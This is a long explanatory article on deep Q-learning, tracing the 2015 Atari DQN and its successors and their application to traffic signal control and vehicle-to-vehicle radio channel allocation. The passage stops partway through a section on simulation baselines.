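# Deep Q-learning for connected devices and vehicles, from the 2015 Atari result to real networks and roads

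## Trial-and-error learning and the control of networks

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns which actions to take through trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Deep Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning that uses a neural network to estimate how much reward each available action will bring in the long run. The best-known version is the deep Q-network, which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2015 after training it on 49 Atari video games. Researchers have since proposed deep Q-learning for connected devices, traffic signals, driving and the radio channels that vehicles share. In each case, a device repeatedly acts on a system that changes in response.

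At some crossroads, wire loops under the asphalt detect passing vehicles. Every few seconds the signal controller reads the loops and chooses a phase, which is a set of movements that can safely have green together, such as through traffic going north and south. Cars then leave the lanes that have green and queue in the others before the controller reads the loops again.

The controller is the *agent*, the program that observes, chooses actions and learns. Its *action* is choosing a phase. The *state* is the full condition of the junction, including the position and speed of every vehicle, and the agent never has all of this information. It receives an *observation*, which is limited when it comes from loop detectors because they register a vehicle only while it is on top of them. Wei, Zheng and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods* that many junctions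 have no loop detectors, or have detectors in poor repair.

After each action the agent receives a *reward*, a single number. For a traffic signal, it might be minus the number of cars waiting, so the best possible score is zero. The designer chooses how to calculate the reward, and that choice determines what the agent learns. Prashanth and Bhatnagar (2011), in *Reinforcement Learning With Function Approximation for Traffic Signal Control*, counted both the queue on each lane and the time that lane had spent on red, because an agent that counts only queues could leave two cars on a side street waiting indefinitely. They also gave more weight to lanes on the main road.

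A *policy* is the rule that maps what the agent observes to an action. "Give green to the longest queue" is a policy, and it sounds sensible. In Prashanth and Bhatnagar's simulations it ended in gridlock: the cars with green could not get across the junction, so their queue stayed the longest and the signal never changed. The rule had no foresight. Reinforcement learning supplies some by adding up future rewards. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards from now on, the agent tries to maximise

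r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the value Prashanth and Bhatnagar used, a car waiting ten steps from now counts about a third as much as a car waiting now. With γ = 0 only the next reward would matter.

A *Markov decision process* consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state and action are enough to determine the odds of what comes next, so that earlier history adds nothing. Real traffic fits this only roughly. A platoon of cars that left a signal half a kilometre away will reach the next junction in about half a minute, but the queue lengths there don't yet reflect it. In *Reinforcement Learning for True Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, an early attempt at a learning signal, Abdulhai, Pringle and Karakoulas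 (2003) conceded that engineers make the assumption in practice even where it may not strictly hold.

### Q-learning with a table

Christopher Watkins proposed Q-learning in his 1989 doctoral thesis, and *Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) gave a detailed proof that it finds the best policy under certain conditions. The method keeps a number, the *Q-value*, for every pair of a state and an action. The Q-value is an estimate of the total discounted future reward of taking that action in that state and acting as well as possible afterwards. An agent with correct Q-values needs no model of the world, because it can look up the current state and take the action with the highest Q-value.

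Learning consists of correcting the numbers. The agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r, finds itself in a new state s′, and replaces one entry in the table:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, b)]

The bracket contains the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action b in the new state, according to the current table. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old entry moves towards this sum.

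A junction where a side street meets a main road serves as a toy example of the arithmetic. The side-street queue is either short or long. The controller can keep the light green for the main road or give the green to the side street. The reward at each step is minus the delay in that step, in invented units.

| Queue now | Action | Reward | Queue next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Hold | −1 | Long |
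| Short | Serve | −2 | Short |
| Long | Hold | −6 | Long |
| Long | Serve | −5 | Short |

The agent does not know this table of consequences and has to discover it. All four Q-values start at zero, and both α and γ are 0.5. Five steps might go like this:

| Step | Queue and action | Reward | Best Q-value in next state | New evidence | Entry before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short, hold | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 → −0.5 |
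| 2 | Long, hold | −6 | 0 | −6 | 0 → −3 |
| 3 | Long, serve | −5 | 0 | −5 | 0 → −2.5 |
| 4 | Short, serve | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 → −1 |
| 5 | Short, hold | −1 | −2.5 | −2.25 | −0.5 → −1.375 |

After step 4, holding still looks better than serving when the queue is short (−0.5 against −1). In step 5, holding again earns a reward of −1, but the agent now has a low estimate for the long-queue state that follows, so the entry for holding falls below the entry for serving. This order is not yet stable, because serving once more would lower its entry to −1.75 and put holding ahead again. If the agent keeps trying both actions in both states, the values settle at −4 for serving and −4.5 for holding when the queue is short, and at −7 and −9.5 when it is long. Serving is therefore the better choice even when the queue is short, although its immediate penalty is twice that of holding.

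Watkins and Dayan's proof requires bounded rewards and a learning rate that shrinks slowly enough that learning doesn't stop early, but fast enough that random noise averages out. A constant rate works in the toy junction only because nothing there is random. The proof also requires that the agent keep trying every action in every state indefinitely. The agent therefore needs *exploration*, which means taking actions that don't currently look best in order to learn about them. Abdulhai and colleagues had good results when their signal took the best-looking action with probability 0.9 and a random one otherwise.

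The toy table has four entries. A small road network with ten lanes, each with 20 possible queue lengths, has 20¹⁰ states, or about ten trillion. Prashanth and Bhatnagar put the full table for a two-junction corridor of this size, actions included, at around 10¹⁴ entries, and the table for a grid of nine junctions at around 10¹⁰¹. Memory is one obstacle, as Ziemke, Alegre and Bazzan (2021) note in *Reinforcement learning vs. rule-based adaptive traffic signal control*, citing Sutton and Barto's standard textbook. At four bytes an entry, the smaller of these tables fills 400 terabytes. Getting enough experience is a bigger obstacle. An agent that met a new combination of queues every second would need more than 300,000 years to see each of them once, and one visit is not enough. The agent also learns each entry separately, so a lesson about twelve waiting cars does not change the entry for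 thirteen.

Coarser categories shrink the table but blur distinctions that may matter. Prashanth and Bhatnagar described each lane's queue only as low, medium or high and its time on red as short or long, and then replaced the table with a weighted sum of these features. This left about 200 numbers to learn for the nine-junction grid. In simulation, the compact version also beat two full-table versions on the one small network where those could run. However, the 1992 convergence proof covers look-up tables, and Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may fail to converge with other representations. The deep Q-network also gives up the proof's guarantee for a compact representation, but uses a neural network instead of a weighted sum.

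### Schedules, rules and models

Engineers had been timing signals for decades without any learning. The simplest method is a fixed schedule worked out from past traffic counts. A formula that F. V. Webster published in 1958 sets the length of the cycle, the time in which every phase has its turn. *GuideLight* (2024), a paper on making learned signals more practical, gives it as

C = (1.5L + 5) / (1 − Y)

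where L is the time lost in each cycle and Y is the sum, over the phases, of how heavily each one's busiest lane is loaded. With 12 seconds lost and Y at 0.7, the cycle comes to 77 seconds. A schedule needs no detectors, and the US Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual* recommends it for closely spaced junctions with regular traffic, typically downtown. It cannot respond to anything the counts did not contain.

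Hand-written rules can adapt traffic signals to current conditions. Under actuated signal control, detectors extend or end a green within preset limits. Max-pressure control compares, for each phase, the queues on the lanes leading in with those on the lanes leading out. It gives green to the phase with the largest difference, which avoids sending cars into a road that is already full. SCATS, from Sydney, and SCOOT, from Britain, work on a larger scale. A regional layer adjusts the cycle length for a group of junctions, and local controllers handle the details. Both systems date from the 1970s and are still widely used. *sumoITScontrol* (2026), a collection of controllers for traffic simulation, treats max-pressure and the SCOOT/SCATS family as the two approaches that still dominate.

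More ambitious controllers use a mathematical model of traffic. They predict the queues over some horizon, search for the best sequence of phases, carry out only the first decision, and then start again with fresh measurements. Pittsburgh has run one such system, Surtrac, on its streets. These methods look ahead as reinforcement learning does, but they depend on a good model and enough computing power to solve the problem again at every step.

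Most traffic signals use simpler control. A 2023 survey by the US Department of Transportation, published as *ITS Technologies at Signalized Intersections* (2025), found that nearly every agency that runs signals used detectors. Only 36% of state districts and 21% of local agencies had adaptive control, which keeps re-optimising signal timings, and most of the districts that had it used it at fewer than a quarter of their junctions. Adaptive control can bring gains without learning. The department's page *Adaptive Signals* reports that it cut travel time by just over 9% across eight corridors in Florida. Outperforming a fixed schedule is therefore not enough to justify using a learned controller.

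Engineers turned to trial-and-error learning mainly because it might let them do without a traffic model. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the example of systems that predict when cars from one signal will reach the next. A single general formula cannot reflect the side streets and driveways along each stretch of road, whereas an agent could learn their effects from experience. Supervised learning, which copies from labelled examples, was not much help because existing signals follow preset plans and so, as Wei and colleagues observe, leave too little data to tell good plans from bad. Trial-and-error learning also does the heavy computation before deployment, so little is needed once the controller is running. *A Critical Review of Traffic Signal Control and A Novel Unified View* (Wang, Abdulhai and Sanner, 2022) lists both advantages as the reasons researchers turned to the method in the early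 2000s.

Abdulhai and colleagues got encouraging results in their own narrow test. Their agent controlled one simulated crossing of two roads with no turning traffic. It observed four queue lengths and the time since the last change, and through most of each cycle it decided every second whether to change the lights. In steady traffic it did about as well as a fixed schedule. When flows varied, its average delay was 38% to 44% of the schedule's. Fixed schedules are weakest in variable traffic, and the experiment did not include actuated signals, which the researchers argued behave much like fixed ones in heavy congestion. Such comparisons remain hard to interpret. *sumoITScontrol* leaves reinforcement learning out of its benchmark on the grounds that the results depend too much on training and tuning for each scenario.

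Roads and radio networks also differ from Atari games in ways that affect all later attempts to apply the method to them. Cars and data packets keep arriving while the controller computes, unlike an emulator, which can wait for the next move, so an observation may be out of date before the agent acts on it. An Atari game has one player, but a city has hundreds of signals, each affecting the traffic that reaches its neighbours. If the neighbours are also learning, the probabilities of what follows a given action keep changing, although the convergence proof assumes they are fixed. Mistakes are also more serious on a road than in a game, which can be restarted. A green light that ends sooner than drivers expect raises the risk of rear-end collisions, according to the Federal Highway Administration's manual. Abdulhai and colleagues found that their agent needed 200 to 400 practice runs, each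 covering a two-hour rush hour, before its performance was reasonably stable. They planned to do that practice on a simulator and to allow only small, cautious experiments once the signal was on a street.

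## How the 2015 deep Q-network learns

In the early 2010s, researchers at DeepMind, an AI company in London, tested whether Q-learning could work directly from the picture on a screen, using games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained neural networks on seven games. The networks outscored earlier methods on six games and an expert human player on three. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) extended the test to 49 games with a larger network and a more stable training procedure. The name deep Q-network, or DQN, now usually means this 2015 version.

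A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights gradually to bring the outputs closer to target values. In DQN, the input is the screen and the outputs are Q-values, so the network replaces the table. DQN still computes targets using the rule that Watkins and Dayan analysed. But each update changes weights that all the estimates share, so what the agent learns from one screen carries over to similar ones. This sharing also makes training unstable, and much of DQN's design is meant to control the instability.

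### From pixels to Q-values

An Atari frame is a colour picture of 210 × 160 pixels, and the console draws 60 of them a second. Some games draw certain objects only on alternate frames, so a preprocessing program compares each frame with the one before and keeps the higher value of every pixel. It then keeps only the brightness and shrinks the picture to 84 × 84. A single picture does not show which way a ball is moving, so the network receives a stack of the last four, 28,224 numbers in all. With 256 levels of brightness, there are about 10 to the power 68,000 possible stacks, too many for a table with an entry for each.

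Three convolutional layers process the stack. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. At each position, a filter computes a weighted sum of the values beneath it. Because the same filter covers the whole picture, a filter that responds to a ball in the top corner also responds to a ball at the bottom.

| Layer | Operation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 32 filters of 8 × 8, moving 4 pixels at a time | 32 maps of 20 × 20 |
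| Convolution 2 | 64 filters of 4 × 4, moving 2 at a time | 64 maps of 9 × 9 |
| Convolution 3 | 64 filters of 3 × 3, moving 1 at a time | 64 maps of 7 × 7 |
| Hidden layer | Each unit connects to all 3,136 numbers from the last maps | 512 numbers |
| Output layer | One unit per action | 4 to 18 Q-values |

After every layer except the last, the network replaces negative numbers with zero. Without this step, the layers together would compute only a weighted sum of the inputs, the kind of representation Prashanth and Bhatnagar used for their traffic signals. The network's layer sizes give it about 1.7 million weights, nearly all in the connections to the 512 hidden units.

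The actions are combinations of joystick direction and fire button. DQN computes the Q-values of all actions in a single pass through the network, whereas some earlier designs took the action as an input and needed a separate pass for each one. The agent is given the number of actions in a game but must learn what each one does.

### Acting, storing and updating

The agent makes a decision on every fourth frame, and the emulator repeats the chosen action on the frames in between. That comes to 15 decisions a second. Training repeats the following cycle:

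1. The agent picks a random action with probability ε (epsilon) and otherwise the action with the highest Q-value. This form of exploration has the name *epsilon-greedy*. Training starts with ε at 1, so every action is random, and lowers it steadily to 0.1 over the first million frames.
2. The emulator carries out the action and returns a new screen and the change in the score, which is the reward.
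3. The agent stores the old input, the action, the reward and the new input as one *transition*, in a memory that holds the latest million.
4. On every fourth decision, the training program draws a *minibatch* of 32 stored transitions at random, computes a target for each and adjusts the weights.
5. Every 10,000 decisions, the program copies the weights into a second network, the *target network*, which supplies the targets until the next copy.

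The intervals for updating and copying come from *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015), which reports a repeat of the experiment.

The memory and the target network keep the weights from growing without limit. In the early 1990s, a neural network learned by trial and error to play backgammon as well as the best human players. Researchers then spent some twenty years trying to repeat that success elsewhere, but Parr (2025) recalls in *DQN and Atari Games* that they often ended up with bad policies or with weights that went to infinity.

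One cause of unstable training is that consecutive screens are almost identical. A network trained on them in order would keep adjusting to the same situation and lose some of what it had learned about others. The agent's behaviour adds to the problem because it determines which data come next. Mnih and colleagues give the example of an agent that estimates moving left is best. Most of its training data then come from the left of the screen, and if it switches to preferring the right, the data shift to the right too. This feedback loop can make the estimates oscillate or diverge.

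*Experience replay* draws transitions at random from memory, which breaks up the sequence in which they occurred. A million transitions cover about 18 hours of play under many past versions of the policy, so a minibatch mixes very different situations. Replay also makes better use of the data, because each transition is used in about eight updates on average before newer ones replace it. But at one byte per pixel, storing a million of these small pictures takes about 7 gigabytes, far more than a cheap sensor has.

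Q-learning can reuse old transitions because its target depends on the best action in the next state, regardless of which action the agent took there. Researchers call methods with this property *off-policy*.

The target network deals with a different cause of instability. Changing one entry in a table leaves the others unchanged. In a network, raising the value of one screen usually raises the value of the next screen too, because the two look similar. The next screen's value is part of the target, so the target rises along with the estimate. Freezing the target network for 10,000 decisions, or about 11 minutes of play, keeps the target fixed while the estimate moves toward it.

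Training reduces a *loss function*, a measure of how far the estimates are from their targets:

L(θ) = average of [r + γ × max Q(s′, b; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ)]²

Here θ denotes the weights of the network being trained, and θ⁻ denotes those of the target network. The average is over randomly drawn transitions, and the maximum is over the actions b available in the new state s′. Each update changes θ in the direction that lowers the loss and leaves θ⁻ unchanged.

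Suppose the agent hits an enemy and earns a reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.99, the target network's highest Q-value for the next screen is 5, and the current estimate for the action is 4. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95, and the error is 5.95 − 4 = 1.95. DQN clips errors to between −1 and 1, so the update uses an error of 1. If the shot had ended the game, there would be no future reward to add, so the target would be 1 and the error of −3 would be clipped to −1. In both cases, the estimate doesn't jump to the target, because each weight moves by only a small amount that depends on the clipped error and on how strongly that weight affects the output.

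Error clipping limits how much a single surprising transition can change the network. DQN also clips rewards during training, because a learning rate that suits a game scored in ones would be far too high for a game scored in thousands. All positive rewards become 1, all negative ones become −1, and zero stays zero. Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that this could hurt performance, since the agent cannot tell a large reward from a small one. The loss of information would be serious for a traffic signal whose reward is minus the number of waiting cars. It would receive −1 whether one car or thirty were waiting, so its designer would have to rescale the reward instead.

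### The scores and the practice behind them

After training, each network played its game 30 times for up to five minutes, with ε at 0.05. For comparison, a professional games tester practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 rounds under the same time limit, with the sound off. The researchers put every game on a common scale:

100 × (DQN score − random score) / (human score − random score)

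Random play scores 0% and the tester scores 100%. DQN beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of the 49 games. It scored above 75% on 29 games, which the researchers counted as broadly comparable to the tester, and it matched or beat the tester on 23 of those. Van Hasselt and colleagues report a median of 93.5% and a mean of 241%. The mean is much higher because of a few very high scores, such as 401 points in Breakout against the tester's 32.

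The best-known example of planning by the agent also comes from Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The agent learned to dig a tunnel at one end of the wall so that the ball went through and knocked out bricks from behind. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, called such strategies surprisingly far-sighted.

DQN scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to get past ropes, ladders and a deadly skull to fetch a key, which takes about 70 decisions (Lintunen and Machado, 2026, *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*). Random actions almost never produce such a sequence. As long as every reward is zero, the targets contain no information about which action is better, and more training does not help. In *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, Hosu and Rebedea (2016) started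 training from positions saved during human play, and their agent did substantially better than earlier ones. Control problems with rare rewards present the same difficulty, but their designers can often choose a reward that arrives at every step.

The agent practised for about 38 days of play, more than 450 times the tester's two hours, although the computer got through it in about a week on one graphics processor. Mnih and colleagues equate those 38 days with 50 million frames, which would last less than ten days at 60 frames a second. The figure makes sense as a count of decisions, because 50 million decisions of four frames each would last 38.6 days. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained for 50 million steps, or 200 million frames, and CleanRL, a collection of reinforcement learning programs, traces the same figures to the original code.

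The same algorithm learned all 49 games, but it trained a separate network from scratch for each one. Josiah Hanna of the University of Wisconsin–Madison notes in lecture slides that the network trained on Breakout cannot play Pong. The design and its settings, such as the learning rate and the size of the memory, were the same for every game. The researchers chose these through informal trials on five games and then applied them unchanged to the other 44. A comparable result for a city would be a single training procedure that worked at every junction but had to be run separately for each.

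### Which parts mattered

Mnih and colleagues measured what the components contributed by running an *ablation*, in which they trained versions of the agent with parts removed. They used five games and trained for a shorter period, 10 million frames. Lecture slides by Brunskill (*CNNs and Deep Q Learning*, 2022) and by Parr reproduce the scores. The last column shows an agent that kept both replay and the target network but replaced the deep network with a single linear layer, in effect a weighted sum of the pixels.

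| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both | Both, linear layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 | 3 |
| Enduro | 29 | 142 | 831 | 1,006 | 62 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 7,447 | 2,345 |
| Seaquest | 276 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 | 656 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 | 301 |

Replay raised scores more than the target network did in four of the games, while the reverse was true in Seaquest. Scores were highest in every game when the agent used both. The 2013 agent used replay without a target network, and its developers reported no divergence on any of their seven games, which is consistent with the fairly good results in the replay-only column.

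Brunskill compares the linear agent with a deep network that had neither replay nor a target network, and concludes that a deep network alone sometimes made results worse. The comparison is uneven because the linear agent had both. When the deep network also had both, it scored at least three times as much as the linear agent in every game. All the figures are the best average that a version reached at any check during training, so they are somewhat inflated, and they don't include any measure of how much repeated runs would differ.

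### Overestimated values

Taking the maximum in the target causes an error that neither replay nor the target network removes. Suppose three actions all have a true value of 0, and the network estimates them at +1, 0 and −1. The estimates are correct on average, but DQN uses the highest, +1, so the target is 0.99 too high after discounting. That inflated value raises the targets for the states that lead there.

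Having more actions usually makes the overestimate larger. Van Hasselt and colleagues worked out the case in which all m actions are equally good and the errors are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. The highest estimate is then too high by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average, which is 0.5 for three actions and 0.89 for the 18 actions of a full Atari joystick. Overestimating every action by the same amount would do no harm, because the best action would still rank highest. In practice the errors differ between actions and can change the ranking. DQN's value estimates were too high in all 49 games, and in Asterix and Wizard of Wor its scores dropped as the estimates rose.

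Their remedy, *Double DQN*, changes only the target:

target = r + γ × Q(s′, b\*; θ⁻), where b\* is the action with the highest Q(s′, b; θ)

Double DQN selects the action with the current network and takes that action's value from the target network, whereas plain DQN uses the target network for both. Suppose the current network estimates the three worthless actions from the earlier example at +1, 0 and −1, and the target network estimates them at −0.5, +1 and −0.5. Plain DQN would use the target network's maximum, +1. Double DQN would use the target network's value for the first action, −0.5, because the current network rates that action highest. This value is also wrong, but if the two networks' errors were independent, such mistakes would fall on both sides of zero and average out.

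The two networks in Double DQN are not fully independent, because the target network is an older copy of the current one. Immediately after each copy, the two are identical and Double DQN does not correct overestimation. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) therefore treats Double DQN as a partial solution.

Even so, Double DQN raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7%, using settings that Mnih and colleagues had chosen for plain DQN. The score on Asterix rose from 70% to 180%, but the score on Centipede fell from 63% to 21%. The gap between the medians was wider in a harder test, where the agents started from positions a human expert had reached and played for up to 30 minutes. DQN's median was 47.5% and Double DQN's was 88.4%. The longer games may explain some of DQN's drop, but the result also suggests that part of its skill depended on familiar openings.

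Papers on control often use two further modifications, which Tan and Brunskill (2018), in *CNNs and Deep Q Learning*, explain. Prioritised replay draws the more informative transitions more often. A *dueling network* splits each Q-value into two parts:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − average of A(s, b) over all actions b

V is the value of being in the state, and A is the advantage of one action over the others. The split helps when most actions lead to similar results, as at a junction late at night, because the network can learn whether a state is good or bad without relearning it for each action. Rainbow, a successor to DQN, combines both modifications with Double DQN and three others.

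### Variation between training runs

Two runs of the same training program can produce very different policies. The *random seed*, the number that starts the program's random number generator, affects the initial weights, the exploratory actions and the samples drawn from memory. An agent that happens to find a reward early then collects different data than an agent that does not.

The error bars in the 2015 results do not capture this, because they show the spread over 30 test games without repeated training. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained with six seeds and plotted the median and the range. Later results show how much the seed can matter. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, Lintunen and Machado list a median of 27.9 for five DQN runs but a mean of only 22.4, which four runs near 28 and one near zero would give. Recent methods also vary between runs. *Sample-Efficient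 Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) lists an average of 865 points in the game Alien for MeanQ, which averages several Q-networks, with a standard deviation of 310 across five runs.

A reported score also depends on which point in training it comes from. The 2015 procedure kept the best policy found in regular checks, and DQN scored 380 in the game Venture. Lintunen and Machado instead average scores over the last tenth of training, and their median for DQN in Venture is 31. The programs and test rules also differed, so the reporting rule explains only part of the gap. For a network or a road, the average over several complete training runs is more useful, since an operator who trains a controller once may get a bad run. If a study trains each method only once, a lead of a few per cent may be luck.

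### Atari in 2025 and 2026

Learning agents long ago passed the human reference scores on the standard benchmark, which has grown to 57 games. *Playing Atari Space Invaders with Sparse Cosine Optimized Policy Evolution* (2025) reports that an agent by Badia and colleagues beat the human scores on every game, using methods that included an episodic memory and training spread over many machines. Much current research is on learning from less practice.

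The Atari 100K test allows 100,000 decisions on each of 26 games, one five-hundredth as many as DQN had. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) equates this to 1.85 hours of play, close to the human tester's practice time, and names EfficientZero V2 as the leading method in mid-2025. EfficientZero V2 searches ahead before each move. Some games remain hard to learn that quickly. In Alien and Amidar, the best averages in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* are about a sixth of the human scores. Researchers are also still working on stability. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) uses the same 26 games to test a new way to steady the updates.

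Other researchers work on the games that DQN failed at. Lintunen and Machado built Wayfarer, an agent that discovers *options*, which are short skills such as climbing down a ladder, and chooses among these and single joystick moves. It builds on DQN, with replay, a target network and most of Rainbow's additions. After 200 million frames, as many as DQN had, its median score in Montezuma's Revenge was 5,108, compared with a human reference of 4,753. DreamerV3, which learns a model of the game and practises inside it, scored 2,524, and DQN again scored zero. No agent in the comparison achieved a positive score in Pitfall!, another exploration game.

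Wayfarer also faced stricter rules than the original DQN. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists *sticky actions* among the later refinements. Under this rule, the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the one the agent chose, so a memorised sequence of moves no longer works. In *Physical Atari* (2026), Javed, Modayil and colleagues went further and had a robot work a real joystick in front of a camera.

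### Learning values or learning a policy

DQN is a *value-based* method: it learns Q-values, and its policy is simply to take the action with the highest one. A *policy-gradient method* adjusts the policy directly. Its network outputs a probability for each action, the agent draws an action accordingly, and training makes the action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse. In the simplest form, the weights change in proportion to

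A(s, a) × gradient of log π(a | s; θ)

where π(a | s; θ) is the probability of action a in state s, and A(s, a) is the advantage, the amount by which the action did better than the policy's average.

The most widely used version is PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which limits how far one round of training can push the policy. With the usual limit of 20%, if an action had a probability of 0.20 and turned out well, training stops pushing its probability up once it reaches 0.24. Parr describes PPO as the most popular method in reinforcement learning as of autumn 2025. PPO also trains a second function that estimates values, to help judge whether an action did better than expected, so the two families overlap.

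Policy-gradient methods suit many control problems because the quantities to control are often continuous. DQN needs an output for every possible action, and a car's acceleration or a radio's transmission power can take any value in a range. A designer can divide each range into steps, but five transmitters with ten power levels each have 100,000 joint settings. A policy network can instead output an average and a spread for each transmitter, ten numbers in all, and draw each power level from the resulting distribution. *Playing Atari Space Invaders with Sparse Cosine Optimized Policy Evolution* cites the strong results of PPO, a policy-gradient method, in continuous control, and adds that PPO is simpler to implement than earlier methods and works with more kinds of network.

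Another advantage of PPO is that it changes action probabilities in limited steps. In DQN, a small change in two nearly equal Q-values can switch the agent from one action to another, which Mnih and colleagues identified as a source of instability. PPO's policy can also remain partly random, which helps when several identical radios share a set of channels, because a fixed rule would send all radios with the same observation to the same channel.

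PPO needs more data than DQN because it learns from the current policy's recent actions and then discards them, whereas DQN uses a stored transition about eight times. The extra data matters little when a simulator can generate millions of steps overnight, and most studies of traffic and radio control train in simulators. It would matter a great deal if training took place on real streets. Replay is less useful when many agents learn at once, because stored transitions reflect how the other agents used to behave. MAPPO, the multi-agent version of PPO, uses fresh data. Each agent acts on its own observation, while a shared value estimate uses information from all of them during training.

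DQN still suits problems where a single controller chooses from a short list of actions, such as the phases of one traffic signal or a few radio channels.

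## Radio sharing between vehicles

On a busy road, many transmitters choose radio channels at the same time, and each choice changes the interference that the others receive. This complicates a task that otherwise seems well suited to DQN because the list of actions is short. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Resource Allocation in V2V Communications*, Ye and Li (2017) treated every direct link between two cars as a separate agent. Many later studies built on their design.

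Connected cars use two kinds of link. A V2V (vehicle-to-vehicle) link connects two cars directly and carries short safety messages, such as the sender's position, speed and heading. A V2I (vehicle-to-infrastructure) link connects a car to a base station and carries heavier traffic such as video. In this design, each V2I link has its own slice of spectrum, called a sub-band, and the V2V links reuse those sub-bands. A V2V link therefore interferes with the V2I link whose sub-band it uses, and with any other V2V link that uses the same one.

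Interference lowers the rate at which a link can carry data. The upper limit is

rate = W × log₂(1 + S / (I + N))

where W is the width of the sub-band, S the power of the wanted signal, I the interference and N the background noise. Suppose a car has to send 2,120 bytes on a sub-band 1 MHz wide. If the signal is three times as strong as the interference and noise together, the limit is 2 megabits a second and the message takes about 8.5 milliseconds. If a nearby transmitter pushes the ratio down to one tenth, the limit drops to about 0.14 megabits a second and the message takes 123 milliseconds. That is too late, because safety messages have to arrive within 100 milliseconds.

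A base station could assign the sub-bands centrally, but it would first need measurements from every link, and these go out of date quickly when cars move. Ye and Li estimate that the reporting traffic grows in proportion to speed and to the square of the number of vehicles. Finding the best assignment is also computationally hard. For both reasons, they had each link choose its own sub-band.

### From joystick moves to sub-bands

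Ye, Li and Juang (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Resource Allocation for V2V Communications*, developed the idea into the version that most later papers cite, which appeared in a journal in 2019. Before each decision, a link observes:

- the strength of its own channel on every sub-band
- how strongly its transmitter reaches the base station on every sub-band, which indicates how much it would disturb the V2I links
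- the interference it received on every sub-band in the previous time slot
- how many times its neighbours used each sub-band in that slot
- the share of the message it still has to send, and the time left

Each action combines a sub-band with one of three power levels: 23, 10 or 5 dBm (about 200, 10 or 3 milliwatts), so there are three times as many actions as sub-bands. Ye and colleagues don't specify the number of sub-bands. *Graph Neural Networks and Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Resource Allocation for V2X* (2024), a later design with the same three power levels, gives example sizes that imply 20. That would mean 60 actions and, from the list above, 82 input numbers.

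An Atari game supplies its own score, but here the designers had to write one:

reward = 0.1 × (sum of V2I rates) + 0.9 × (sum of V2V rates) − (time already used)

The two sums discourage a link from interfering heavily with others. The time penalty grows as the 100 milliseconds run out. At any given moment it is the same for every action, so it can affect the choice only if penalties stop on delivery, which lets a link avoid later ones by finishing sooner. The weights do not directly show which goal matters more, because rates and times have different units. A more serious weakness is that the reward adds up all the links, so extra capacity on one can offset a missed deadline on another. The 2017 version treated the deadline more strictly, giving a link the V2I capacity as its reward while it met the latency limit and −20 when it did not.

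The network has three hidden layers of 500, 250 and 120 units. All are fully connected, so every unit takes in every number from the layer before. With 82 inputs and 60 outputs, the network has about 204,000 weights, roughly an eighth of the Atari network's total. Convolutional filters suit pictures because neighbouring pixels are related, but a list of radio measurements has no such layout.

| Part | Atari, 2015 | V2V radio, 2018 |
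|---|---|---|
| Observation | Four screens, 28,224 numbers | Radio measurements, remaining data and time, 82 numbers with 20 sub-bands |
| Network | Three convolutional layers and one hidden layer | Three fully connected hidden layers |
| Actions | 4 to 18 joystick moves | 60 pairs of sub-band and power |
| Reward | Change in the game's score | Formula combining data rates and elapsed time |
| Practice | Game emulator | Radio and traffic simulator |
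| Agents | One | One for every V2V link |

Most of the learning procedure carried over unchanged, including epsilon-greedy exploration, experience replay and targets computed from older weights. The target formula in the paper omits the discount factor and uses the current state where Q-learning uses the next one. This looks like a notation error, since the training program stores the next state with each transition.

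Ye and colleagues also adapted the method to messages meant for every car nearby. Cars can rebroadcast these messages to extend their reach, but if every car does so, the channel fills with copies. In this version each car is an agent, and for each message it has heard, it either picks a sub-band to rebroadcast on or stays silent, which gives 21 actions when there are 20 sub-bands. The observation now includes how often the car has heard the message and the distance to the nearest car that sent it.

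### The simulation and its baselines

The simulation followed an urban test case from 3GPP, the body that writes mobile-network standards. Nine city blocks form a Manhattan-style grid, and buildings obstruct some of the links. Cars drive at 36 km/h, the radio works at 2 GHz, and each car sends to three nearby cars. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for V2X Resource Allocation* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) lists the study as covering 60 to 300 V2V links, or 20 to 100 cars at three links per car.

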